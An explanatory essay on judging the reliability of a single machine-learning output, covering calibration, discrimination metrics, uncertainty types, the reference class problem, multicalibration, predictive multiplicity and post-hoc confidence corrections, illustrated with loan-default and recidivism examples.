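# Judging whether a single AI output is reliable enough to act on

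## What does it mean for one model output to be reliable?

An output is whatever a model returns for one input: a class, a score or a written answer. Its reliability is how likely that particular output is to be correct, whereas accuracy is the share of correct outputs over many cases. The difference matters to people who must decide whether to act on a single output, such as a loan officer who is shown a 30% risk of default for an applicant, or a patient who describes her symptoms to a chatbot and reads its answer. At best, they know how often the model was right on an earlier set of test cases.

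Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, point out that a patient wants to know how reliable a result is in her own case, not on average. If nothing sets a new case apart from the test cases, the average error is a sensible first guess at the error to expect. Bosnić and Kononenko (2010), in *Automatic selection of reliability estimates for individual regression predictions*, therefore go a little too far when they argue that an average error carries no information about the expected error of one unseen case. But new cases are often set apart, in two ways described in the documentation of RelAI, a software library for judging single predictions. The people the model is now used on may differ from those in its training data, which researchers call distribution shift. Or the new case may belong to a small group on which the model always performed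 badly, while good results elsewhere kept the average high.

### How a model arrives at an output

A classifier sorts inputs into classes, such as "benign" and "malignant". If it is a neural network, it computes one raw score for each class, and a function called softmax turns the raw scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$\sigma(z)_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

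The class with the largest number becomes the prediction, and that number usually serves as the confidence (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, 2017). With two classes, raw scores of 2 and 0 become 88% and 12%. This arithmetic doesn't guarantee that such predictions are right 88% of the time. Hüllermeier and Waegeman reproduce two photographs that an image classifier got wrong, labelling one "typewriter keyboard" with 83% confidence and the other "stone wall" with 88%.

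A risk model works in much the same way, but it reports the probability of one outcome, such as default, and the decision comes afterwards. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) describes a bank that records some features of an applicant (salary, age, use of credit), uses a model to estimate a probability from them, and compares the estimate with a threshold it has chosen. An applicant with a 30% risk of default has a 70% chance of repaying. A bank that requires 80% will turn him down, even though he would probably repay according to the model's estimate. One can check the 30% score only against what happens to many applicants who received it. Any one applicant will either default or not, so the score can't be right or wrong about him in the way a diagnosis can.

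A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the question and the text so far, and the software picks one. If the $T$ tokens of an answer had probabilities $q_1, q_2, \dots, q_T$ when the software picked them, the probability of the whole answer is their product:

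$$P(\text{answer}) = q_1 \times q_2 \times \cdots \times q_T$$

Multiplying the probabilities of ten tokens at 0.9 each gives about 0.35, so a long answer looks improbable regardless of its quality. Researchers often correct for length by taking the $T$-th root, where $T$ is the number of tokens, which gives 0.9 again. The corrected number still describes only one wording of the answer. A doctor could phrase the same diagnosis in a dozen ways, and the model would spread its probability over all of them.

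### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence signal is any number, phrase or flag attached to an output to indicate how likely it is to be correct. For language models, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes the token probabilities just described, verbalized confidence ("I am 80% sure") and behaviour such as hedging or refusing to answer. A model can do well on one signal and badly on another, and the patient normally sees only the text. The developer's documentation may not help her either. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked through the public reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark results but no measure of calibration. They offer this as an illustration, not a full survey.

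Calibration is the match between stated confidence and frequency. Of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. In the notation of Guo and colleagues, with $\hat Y$ for the prediction, $Y$ for the truth and $\hat P$ for the confidence, perfect calibration means

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

Calibration describes groups of outputs, and whether it implies anything about a single output is a separate question. A more accurate model is also not necessarily better calibrated. Guo and colleagues compared a small, older image classifier with a much deeper one on the same data. The deeper network made fewer errors, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the older network's average confidence roughly matched its accuracy.

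Discrimination is how well a confidence signal ranks correct outputs above wrong ones. A signal can have either property without the other, so researchers use several measures. All of them use a confidence $p_i$ and a label $y_i$ for each of $N$ outputs, where $y_i$ is 1 if the output was correct and 0 if it was wrong.

The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the outputs into $M$ bins by confidence, say 0–10%, 10–20% and so on, and compares the average confidence in each bin $B_m$ with the share of correct outputs there:

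$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Expected calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, where 0 is best. The result depends on how the evaluator groups predictions into bins, and papers rarely justify that choice.

The Brier score takes its name from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau, who wanted a way to grade rain forecasts that forecasters could not game:

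$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - y_i)^2$$

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, and again 0 is best. Confident mistakes raise it the most. An error at 99% confidence scores 0.98, while an error at 54% scores only 0.29. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed a version that sums over both outcomes, rain and no rain, so it ranges from 0 to 2, while today's version ranges from 0 to 1.

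The third measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. One can compute it without drawing any curve. Let $s^+$ be the confidence of a randomly chosen correct output and $s^-$ that of a randomly chosen wrong one. Then, with half credit for ties as in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026),

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s^+ = s^-)$$

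*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes AUROC as a bet that, when one correct and one wrong prediction are drawn, the correct one will have the higher confidence. AUROC is how often that bet wins, so 0.5 is no better than a coin flip and 1 is a perfect ranking. A risk model's documentation may include an AUROC that compares defaulters with people who repaid. That figure measures how well the score ranks people, not how well a confidence signal separates the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

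### Two models that are right 90% of the time

Suppose two models each produce 1,000 outputs, 900 of them correct. Model A gives every output 90% confidence. Model B gives 99% confidence to 800 outputs, of which 792 are correct, and 54% to the other 200, of which 108 are correct. Both are perfectly calibrated, since 792 is 99% of 800 and 108 is 54% of 200. Now suppose the user has time to check 200 outputs.

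| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.0576 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Errors found by checking 200 outputs | about 20 | 92 |

With Model A, the user can only pick 200 outputs at random to check. With Model B, she checks the 200 outputs with 54% confidence and finds 92 of the 100 errors, missing the 8 among the outputs she did not check. There are 900 × 100 = 90,000 ways to pair a correct output of Model B with a wrong one. The correct output has the higher confidence in 72,864 of these pairs, and the two are tied in 16,272. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (72,864 + 8,136) / 90,000 = 0.90.

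Model A is as well calibrated as a model can be, but it lacks discrimination. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also start from two models that are right 90% of the time, and they say calibration separates the useful one from the other. That is not strictly correct, since they themselves note that a model which always reports 70% and is right 70% of the time would be perfectly calibrated. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on training language models to report their confidence, says it publishes AUROC alongside the other two measures because a well-calibrated model can still lack discrimination.

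Brier had seen the problem in weather forecasting. In one of his examples, it rained on 3 of 10 occasions. A forecaster who can't tell which occasions are more likely to be rainy does best by forecasting a 30% chance every time. That scores 0.42 on Brier's original scale, where lower is better, while the actual forecasts scored 0.19. Brier wrote that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies does not by itself show how useful the forecasts are. The most useful forecasts are generally close to 0 or 100%.

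A model can also rank its answers well but report the wrong confidence figures. If every confidence figure from Model B were ten points lower, at 89% and 44%, the ranking would not change and the AUROC would stay at 0.90, but the expected calibration error would rise from 0 to 0.10 and the Brier score to 0.0676. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful in deployment because it does not account for the confidence values themselves. Whether it is less useful seems to depend on the task. A user choosing which answers to check first needs only the ranking, but a user deciding whether 54% is good enough for a particular loan or drug dose needs that figure to be accurate.

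### Uncertainty about the outcome and uncertainty about the model

Low confidence can come from randomness in the outcome itself (aleatoric uncertainty) or from not knowing enough, which more data would fix (epistemic uncertainty). Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". Someone who speaks no Swahili may give each answer a 50% chance in both cases, but a dictionary would remove only the uncertainty about the word.

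The loan officer's 30% could reflect either kind of uncertainty. It may rest on thousands of similar past borrowers, three in ten of whom defaulted, some after job losses no one could have foreseen. Or it may be a rough guess from a handful of unusual cases, and the screen would still show 30%. If the officer must decide on the spot, the difference may not matter, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman report that many statisticians make this argument. The difference matters once she can wait, ask for another document or pass the file to a colleague, because more information helps only with the epistemic part.

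The line between the two is less firm than the definitions suggest. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) observes that even a coin toss becomes partly predictable to someone who knows the coin's exact physical state. Similarly, a bank that starts recording job security can learn to predict some of what had looked like chance. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) therefore treats uncertainty as reducible only with respect to a stated resource, such as more data.

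The kind of data matters too. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with a small construction. All training cases come from one group, and a hidden factor that leaves no trace in that group decides the outcome in another. A bank that has only ever lent to employees faces a similar problem when a self-employed person applies. In Young's construction, adding any number of cases from the familiar group leaves the uncertainty unchanged, while a single case from the other group removes it. Real groups of borrowers have more in common than that, so the bank's old records would help somewhat, but collecting more data of the same kind is a poor way to reduce this uncertainty.

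### The person who acts and the person affected

People over-rely on an output when they follow it even though it is wrong and they could have rejected or checked it. They under-rely when they reject an output that is right and would have improved their decision. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how researchers measure reliance, Raees and Papangelis (2026) distinguish both from trust, which is an attitude. Someone who distrusts a chatbot may still paste in its answer to meet a deadline. As an example of over-reliance, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, cite the lawyers who filed a court brief with six citations to cases that a language model had made up.

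Researchers can count how often people make such mistakes in experiments, but they classify each decision by its outcome. A user who accepts all 800 of Model B's high-confidence outputs will follow 8 wrong ones. If she could have checked them, they count as 8 instances of over-reliance, even if accepting all 800 was a sensible policy.

A rejected loan applicant, like the loan officer, wants to know whether the model's output was likely to be correct. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish two arguments he might make when asking the bank to reverse its decision as wrong. He can argue that he would have repaid, or that his true features, properly assessed, put his chance of repaying above the bank's threshold, so the model or the data must have been wrong. The first claim can be true even if the second is false. Suppose applicants like him do have a 70% chance of repaying, and the bank refuses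 them because its threshold is higher. Seven in ten of them would have repaid, and he may well be one of them, but he will have a hard time showing it because the bank never made the loan.

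## Can reliability be measured for a single case at all?

If the rejected applicant argues that his true chance of repaying is above the bank's threshold, he assumes that he has one true chance, which is not obvious. Suppose the bank's records include 5,000 borrowers with permanent jobs, 600 of whom defaulted, and 1,000 borrowers who had recently taken out other loans, 310 of whom defaulted. The applicant has a permanent job and took out another loan last month, so he belongs to both groups. His risk of default is 12% judged by his job and 31% judged by his recent borrowing, and each figure is correct for its group.

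### The reference class problem

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek (2007) writes in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the probability of an event can change depending on how it is classified. Many consider this a fatal objection to defining probability as a frequency, but Hájek argues that the other main interpretations run into versions of the same problem. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) applies his argument to medicine. A doctor who treats a patient's risk as her own degree of belief still has to decide which facts should shape that belief.

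The reliability of an answer also depends on the reference class. A chatbot's diagnosis is already right or wrong when the patient reads it, but the chatbot may be right about 95% of patients with her symptoms and 70% of patients who take the same drugs.

The bank could look only at past borrowers who match the applicant on everything, but it would then have too few people to estimate the default rate precisely. Suppose 40 past borrowers had both a permanent job and a recent loan, and 8 of them defaulted. That gives 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 10% to 35%, so the true rate could still be 12% or 31%. If the bank also matches on age, region and salary, it soon has no past borrowers left to compare him with.

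In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) asks whether the frequency of an outcome among people who match a given person would settle at a stable value as one added more information about that person. He calls this value the "deep" risk and finds little evidence that it exists. Such evidence would be hard to gather because each added detail leaves fewer matching people. With enough detail, the probability might even reach 0 or 1, as it might for a coin toss.

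### Why calibration is a property of groups

Dawid also tries the opposite approach. He lets a forecaster give each case a probability by any method, then checks her probabilities against the outcomes. Suppose it rains every other day and she always forecasts 50%. Her forecasts are perfectly calibrated over all days, but not over the odd days alone, when it rained either every time or never. The strictest check covers every subset of days that one can pick out using the forecaster's own information, such as Tuesdays after two days of rain.

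If two forecasters with the same information both pass this check over an endless series of cases, their forecasts must converge. But we can't conclude anything definite about any one case from this, because a forecaster could change the forecasts for any finite number of cases and still pass. Dawid adds that no method can guarantee a pass for every possible sequence of outcomes.

Calibration compares averages, so a model can be well calibrated even if every individual risk it gives is wrong. Suppose a model gives 100 applicants a 20% risk of default, and 20 of them default. The model is calibrated on these applicants whether each of them really had a 20% risk or 20 were certain to default and the other 80 were certain to repay. In the second case, the model was wrong about every applicant.

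### Calibration on many groups at once

Ordinary calibration can also hide errors about groups that one could have checked. Among the 100 applicants with a 20% score, the 50 with permanent jobs might default 10% of the time and the other 50 might default 30% of the time. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, rules this out for a chosen list of groups, which may overlap. If $f(X)$ is the predicted risk and $Y$ is 1 for a default and 0 otherwise, then for every group $S$ on the list and every score $p$,

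$$\mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid f(X) = p,\ X \in S\,] \approx p$$

If a bank's model meets this condition, the applicant's score has to be consistent with the records of both groups, so the bank can't score him by his job and ignore his recent loan.

It still doesn't determine his score. Suppose 20% of the borrowers who belong to both groups defaulted. One model splits them by age, predicting a 10% default rate for the younger half and 30% for the older half. Another splits them by region, predicting 10% for the south and 30% for the north. If these rates match the records, both models are calibrated among permanent employees and among recent borrowers, yet a young applicant from the north gets 10% from one model and 30% from the other. The bank could add age and region to the list, but then it needs enough young northerners to check, and the reference class problem returns. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein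 (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, note that the multicalibration achievable with realistic amounts of data doesn't determine a single model.

### Reconciling two forecasts that disagree

Roth and colleagues show that such a disagreement is useful. Suppose two models disagree about 200 out of 1,000 past applicants, none of whom were in the training data. One model gives each of the 200 a 12% risk of default and the other gives 31%, so they predict 24 and 62 defaults. The bank checks its records and finds 50 defaults, or 25%. The first model's estimate was 13 percentage points too low, and the second's was 6 points too high.

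The procedure corrects the larger error first, raising the low model's scores for these 200 people by 13 points. The models now differ by 6 points. If the two sides want the models to agree to within 5 points, the procedure lowers the high model's scores by 6 points, and both models give 25%. When each model is higher for some people and lower for others, the procedure handles the two groups separately so that errors in opposite directions can't cancel out.

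Every correction also makes the corrected model more accurate. If the group is a share $\mu$ of all cases and the correction is $\Delta$, the Brier score falls by

$$\mu\,\Delta^2$$

which is 0.2 × 0.13² ≈ 0.0034 for the low model and 0.2 × 0.06² ≈ 0.0007 for the high one. Since a Brier score can't fall below zero, the corrections must come to an end. They stop when the models differ by more than the chosen tolerance for only a small, chosen share of people. Two equally accurate models that disagree about many people therefore can't both be the best available, and anyone with enough data can improve at least one of them.

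Roth and colleagues stress that the result guarantees that the models agree, but not that their predictions are correct. The 200 applicants might consist of 100 people who default 10% of the time and 100 who default 40% of the time. Both models now give all of them 25%, so the procedure stops.

It may also need a lot of data. Roth and colleagues prove that on the order of $1/(\alpha^3 \epsilon^2)$ fresh cases, leaving out logarithmic factors, are enough for models to agree to within $\epsilon$ for all but a share $2\alpha$ of people. They call this remarkably small, since estimating the default rate of a single group that makes up a share $\alpha$ of people already takes on the order of $1/(\alpha \epsilon^2)$ cases. The number also doesn't grow with the complexity of the models. But for agreement to within 5 percentage points for 90% of people, $\alpha = \epsilon = 0.05$ and the formula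 gives 3.2 million cases, so the guarantee is of little use to a bank with a few thousand borrowers.

The procedure seems to do better in practice than the guarantee suggests. In *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) ran it on five public datasets, including German credit records and US census data, with pairs of similarly accurate models built in four different ways. The disagreements shrank quickly until the models were almost identical in all their predictions.

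The models will usually still disagree about a few people. Roth and colleagues imagine Kasey, who is among the last 1% in dispute, and admit that they can say nothing about his true probability. They suggest sending such cases to a panel of experts or using the prediction that favours the person, which is practical for an institution if there are few such cases. Roth and Tolbert (2025) likewise argue in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* that statistical tools can reduce the problem across many predictions but can't solve it for one individual.

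### How equally accurate models come to disagree

Equally accurate models can give different predictions for the same person, which is called predictive multiplicity. An organisation that trains only one model may never learn that another would have disagreed. Suppose two models each sort 1,000 people into "will default" and "will repay" with 80% accuracy. If they are wrong about the same 200 people, they agree about everyone, but if their errors don't overlap, they disagree about 400. Which people a model gets wrong depends partly on choices the developer could reasonably have made differently, such as which records to include.

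Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, describe a way to measure this that works for any type of model:

1. Find the most accurate model of the chosen type.
2. Train many more, changing both the settings and the training data. One can vary the data by bootstrapping, which means drawing records at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
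3. Keep the models whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the best.
4. Run all of them on the person in question and count how many predict each class.

The conflict ratio is the share of models in the minority. If $n_0$ models predict "will repay" and $n_1$ predict "will default",

$$c = \frac{\min(n_0, n_1)}{n_0 + n_1}$$

A person's conflict ratio ranges from 0, when all models agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly. For a whole dataset, $\delta$-ambiguity is the share of people whose conflict ratio is above a chosen level $\delta$. When $\delta = 0$, a person counts if even one model disagrees with the rest.

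Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, use a closely related measure, self-consistency, which is the probability that two models drawn at random from the collection agree about the person. With $B = n_0 + n_1$ models in total,

$$\mathrm{SC} = 1 - \frac{2\,n_0\,n_1}{B(B-1)}$$

They usually train 101 models on bootstrapped data and, unlike Frohnapfel and colleagues, don't discard the less accurate ones.

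| Votes of 101 models | Self-consistency | Conflict ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 101 to 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 100 to 1 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| 82 to 19 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 51 to 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Both measures count predicted classes and ignore the scores behind them. Suppose the bank refuses anyone with a default risk above 20%. If half the models put an applicant's risk at 19% and the other half at 21%, his conflict ratio is 0.5, though the estimates differ by only two percentage points. If half the models put another applicant's risk at 30% and the rest at 70%, his conflict ratio is 0, because every estimate is above the cutoff. Anyone who uses these measures on a risk score should therefore also look at the spread of the scores.

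### What the measurements show

Cooper and colleagues tested their measure on the COMPAS dataset, which records whether defendants in the United States reoffended. They used random forests, which combine many decision trees. About half the people in the test data had a self-consistency below 0.7, meaning at least 19 of the 101 models disagreed with the majority. For nearly a quarter, the models were split almost evenly, so the prediction from any one model was close to a coin flip. On an older set of census records, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, most people had a self-consistency above 0.9.

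On the census records, predictions with low self-consistency were also more likely to be wrong. Cooper and colleagues combined the models into an ensemble that gave no prediction when self-consistency was below 0.75. The error rate was close to 40% among the people it left out and 8% among the rest, compared with 17% for the individual forests on everyone. But Cooper and colleagues point out that all the models can agree and still be wrong, so high self-consistency doesn't prove that a prediction is right.

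Frohnapfel and colleagues tested how many models one needs. They generated artificial data in which half the cases came from a region where the two classes were completely mixed, so good models should split evenly there. The predictions of 10,000 decision trees trained on identical data agreed far too often in that region, while those of just 200 trees trained on bootstrapped data came close to an even split. In a similar test on census data about employment, with at most 253 trees, varying the training data again exposed more conflicts.

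For small decision trees, an existing algorithm can list every tree that is good enough. On COMPAS it found over 2 million, and about 52% of people got a different prediction from at least one of them. Frohnapfel and colleagues found 48% with only 500 retrained trees, so retraining, which takes less computation, misses little in this case. A person counts toward the 52% if even one of the 2 million trees gives a different prediction, so the figure does not mean that half of these predictions are arbitrary.

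The results also depend on how close in accuracy models must be to count as equally accurate. In the test on employment data, the best tree was right 77.6% of the time, and Frohnapfel and colleagues kept every tree within 10 percentage points of that. A tree that is right 68% of the time is clearly worse, and an applicant would have little reason to complain that the bank didn't use it. In follow-up tests with other types of model, the researchers used a stricter margin of 2 points and again found more conflicts when they varied the training data.

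### A case where multiplicity was mild

Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, found much less disagreement in a realistic setting. They studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess inmates' risk of reoffending. They used the records of about 17,500 releases to train simple models that add up points for each risk factor, and tested the models on 1,881 people released in 2019. They collected 78 models that performed within about 1% of the best on the training data and had similar error rates across groups such as men and women. On average, two of these models agreed about 91% of people. All 78 agreed about nearly 70% of people.

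Singh and Castillo also proved how bad it could have been. For $K$ models with an average error rate $e$, and apart from a small rounding term,

$$\text{average self-consistency} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{2K}{K-1}\,e(1-e)$$

The worst case occurs when each person is misclassified by the same share of models. With 78 models and an error rate of 35%, roughly that of the study's basic models on the 2019 releases, the formula gives 54%. The observed 91% is far higher because the models mostly made mistakes about the same people, even though they gave very different numbers of points to many risk factors. Most disagreements were about people whose scores were close to the threshold.

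This is good evidence that having many equally accurate models needn't make most predictions arbitrary. It doesn't show that the earlier COMPAS results were exaggerated, because the studies compared different collections of models. Singh and Castillo required every model to raise the risk score, or leave it unchanged, when a risk factor got worse. They suggest that this requirement and the one on error rates may have helped keep the models in agreement. They also trained all the models on the same records, a practice that hid conflicts in Frohnapfel and colleagues' experiments. Retraining on bootstrapped records would probably have produced more disagreement, though it is hard to say how much.

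Agreement also doesn't mean that the predictions were right, because models can make the same mistakes, and comparing them won't reveal those. Suppose the 78 models had an average error rate of 35%, and were wrong half the time about the 30% of people they disagreed on. Those people would account for 15 of the 35 percentage points. The other 20 would come from the 70% of people on whom all the models agreed, so nearly three in ten unanimous predictions would be wrong.

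For the disputed cases, Singh and Castillo propose giving each inmate the lowest score that any of the models produces, much as Roth and colleagues suggest for Kasey. This raised accuracy on the 2019 releases from 65% for the basic models to 71%, but it missed 31% of the people who went on to reoffend, up from 17%. Whether the higher accuracy justifies missing more reoffenders is a question about prisons and public safety, which measures of multiplicity can't settle.

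### What a claim about one case can mean

If a bank tells a loan applicant that his risk of default is 20%, it can mean that 20% of past borrowers with a permanent job and a recent loan defaulted. That figure is a frequency among similar cases. To make it checkable, the bank has to say which features it used to decide who was similar and how many borrowers it counted. The applicant can then point to a relevant feature that the bank left out.

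The bank can also claim that its decision is stable. For example, 96 of 101 equally accurate models, trained on different samples of its records, might put the applicant on the same side of the threshold. He can then infer that his refusal didn't depend on an arbitrary choice of model. But he can't infer how often people like him default, since the models can all agree on a decision even when applicants like him are as likely to default as to repay. If he is self-employed and the bank has only ever lent to employees, all 101 models may also agree because none of them was trained on anyone like him.

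Dawid comes to a similar practical view after rejecting the idea of an objective individual risk. He imagines having to judge whether a prisoner, Cain, will commit a violent act if released. Nobody can check his estimate of Cain's risk against a true value, but his forecasts for many other people can be checked against what happened. If those forecasts hold up, Dawid thinks others may have "some limited confidence" in the one for Cain.

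## What can be computed about one prediction from a trained classifier or risk model?

A loan officer who sees a 30% risk of default can't tell from the figure alone how far to trust it. With the model and its records, the bank can correct the percentage, estimate how much the prediction would change with different training data, or check how the model did on similar applicants. It can also use conformal prediction, which replaces the single prediction with a set of possible outcomes and limits how often that set misses the actual outcome.

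### Correcting the model's own probability

The cheapest confidence signal is the probability that the model already gives to its top class. Since this is often too high, developers correct it after training. The best-known correction, temperature scaling, divides every raw score by the same number $T$ before applying softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

Raw scores of 2 and 0 give 88% without a correction. With $T = 2$ they become 1 and 0, and the confidence falls to 73%. A $T$ below 1 makes the probabilities more extreme. As *probly* (2026) describes, the developer chooses $T$ on labelled cases held out from training, by minimising the negative log-likelihood:

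$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{y_i}(x_i)$$

Here $p_{y_i}(x_i)$ is the corrected probability of the class that case $i$ really belonged to, so confident mistakes cost the most.

The correction never changes which class has the highest probability. With two classes, it also preserves the ranking of cases by confidence, so it can improve calibration but not discrimination. It can't repair a model that overstates everyone's risk, because it only moves two-class probabilities toward or away from 50%. Platt scaling, an older method, adds a second number that shifts all the scores up or down.

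Temperature scaling can greatly reduce calibration error on data similar to the training data. In *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025), four image classifiers with ordinary training had expected calibration errors between 3.5% and 4.6% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Temperature scaling reduced these errors to between 1.1% and 1.8%.

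A bank probably would not gain as much. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of corrections in nearly 2,000 experiments. It gave each method, including the uncorrected model, a win rate, which is the share of competing methods it beat on the Brier score. On two-class image tasks, the uncorrected model had a win rate of less than 20% and the best correction more than 80%. On two-class tables of data, with the kinds of model that banks commonly use (logistic regression, random forests, boosted trees), the uncorrected model had a win rate of about 50% and the best correction only about 60%. Some corrections made the predictions worse.

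Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues found in 2017 to be the simplest correction and often the most effective, no longer performs best. In the 2026 comparison, the best methods for two classes were Platt scaling and two close relatives of it. For more than two classes, the best method recalculated each class's score from the scores of all the classes, with safeguards against overfitting.

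All these corrections use only the model's output. A salaried applicant and a self-employed applicant with the same raw scores therefore get the same corrected probability, even if the training data included no self-employed borrowers. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that corrections worked well on image classifiers under mild distribution shift but lost their effect as the shift grew, and under severe shift they sometimes made calibration worse.

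Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as a new hospital scanner. Adding unrelated pictures of textures to the held-out cases, about one for every ten real cases, improved the calibration of single models under shift, even for medical scans, which look nothing like the textures. On several tasks, though, calibration on familiar images got worse.

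### Asking several models

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task, for example from different random starting points. The user takes the average of their probabilities as the prediction and the spread as a sign of uncertainty. The previous section used such groups to check whether a decision depends on the choice of model. They can also help separate the two kinds of uncertainty that a single prediction of 30% does not distinguish.

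Suppose five models all put an applicant's risk at 30%, while for another applicant they give 5%, 15%, 30%, 40% and 60%. The average is 30% in both cases. For $M$ models with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_M$ and average $\bar p$, the variance of the outcome splits into two parts:

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(1-p_m) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(p_m-\bar p)^2$$

The total is 0.21 for both applicants. The last term, which measures disagreement among the models, is 0 for the first applicant and 0.037 for the second. It estimates the epistemic part, which more information could remove. It is only an estimate, because models trained on the same records can agree even where those records lack relevant information.

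Researchers have disagreed about whether ensembles are well calibrated. Suppose two calibrated models rely on different evidence and each gives an applicant an 80% chance of repaying. Their combined evidence may justify a higher probability, but the average of their predictions is still 80%. Averaging calibrated models can therefore produce an underconfident ensemble. But Roschewitz and colleagues found that ensembles of three models were better calibrated than single models on both familiar and shifted images, whichever correction they used. Applying temperature scaling to each model before averaging worked better on shifted images, while applying it after averaging usually worked better on familiar ones. The unrelated pictures that helped single models often harmed ensembles.

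The main drawback of an ensemble is that it requires training and running several models. A bank that bought a single finished model can't build an ensemble from it.

### Estimating the effect of other training data

Resampling uncertainty estimation (RUE) tries to get a similar spread from one trained model. *Can You Trust This Prediction?* (Schulam and Saria, 2019) bases the method on the bootstrap, which retrains the model on resampled records, as described in the previous section. RUE approximates the results of that retraining without doing it.

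It uses two quantities from calculus. The gradient of the loss for one record measures how that record pulls on the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. The Hessian measures how sharply the total loss rises when the parameters move, and so how firmly the training data hold them in place. The steps are:

1. Collect the gradients of all $n$ training records in a matrix $L$ and compute the Hessian $H$, adding a small term if needed so that one can invert it.
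2. Draw a bootstrap sample and count how often each record appears in it. These counts form the vector $w$. In the original data each record appears once, which gives a vector of ones, $w_0$.
3. Estimate the parameters that retraining would have produced: $\theta^* \approx \hat\theta - H^{-1}L(w - w_0)$, where $\hat\theta$ stands for the current parameters.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, make a prediction for the new case with each $\theta^*$, and use the spread of these predictions as the uncertainty score.

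For example, suppose a model has one parameter, which it predicts for everyone, and is trained on three past losses of 1, 2 and 6 thousand euros. If training minimises half the squared error, the parameter settles at the average, 3. The gradients are 2, 1 and −3, and the Hessian is 3. If a bootstrap sample leaves out the 1 and includes the 6 twice, the counts change by −1, 0 and +1, so the formula gives 3 − (−2 − 3)/3 ≈ 4.67. Retraining on 2, 6 and 6 gives the same number. The match is exact only because the model is so simple, so for a neural network the formula is an approximation.

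Schulam and Saria tested RUE on eight small datasets where the model predicts a number, such as a house price or the strength of concrete. RUE generally detected large errors better than three other methods that work on a finished model, but its usefulness varied widely. On data from a power plant, every method had an AUROC below 0.56, hardly better than the 0.5 expected from chance. The study also compared probability forecasts built from these scores with published results for deep ensembles, and the ensembles scored better on all eight datasets.

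These results are from 2019 and from networks with a single layer of 50 hidden units. The Hessian of a model with $d$ parameters has $d^2$ entries, so a model with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries. Schulam and Saria suggested ways to avoid storing it but left testing them to later work. *Discriminative Jackknife* (2020) used related mathematics to put error intervals around an already trained model's predictions, again testing on small datasets.

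### Is the case familiar, and was the model right on similar ones?

Schulam and Saria show that the RUE score reflects two older criteria, which Nicora, Rios and colleagues define for classifiers in *Evaluating pointwise reliability of machine learning prediction* (2022). A prediction meets the density principle if the new case is close to the training data, and the local fit principle if the model was accurate on the training cases most similar to the new one.

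A self-employed applicant at a bank that has only lent to employees fails the density check. An employee with a recent loan may pass that check but fail the local fit check if the model often misjudged similar borrowers. The model may report a high probability in both cases. Nicora and colleagues warn against using that probability as a measure of reliability, particularly under distribution shift.

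Both checks depend on what counts as similar, so they run into the reference class problem again. RUE measures similarity using the model's gradients, while most other methods use ordinary distances between recorded features.

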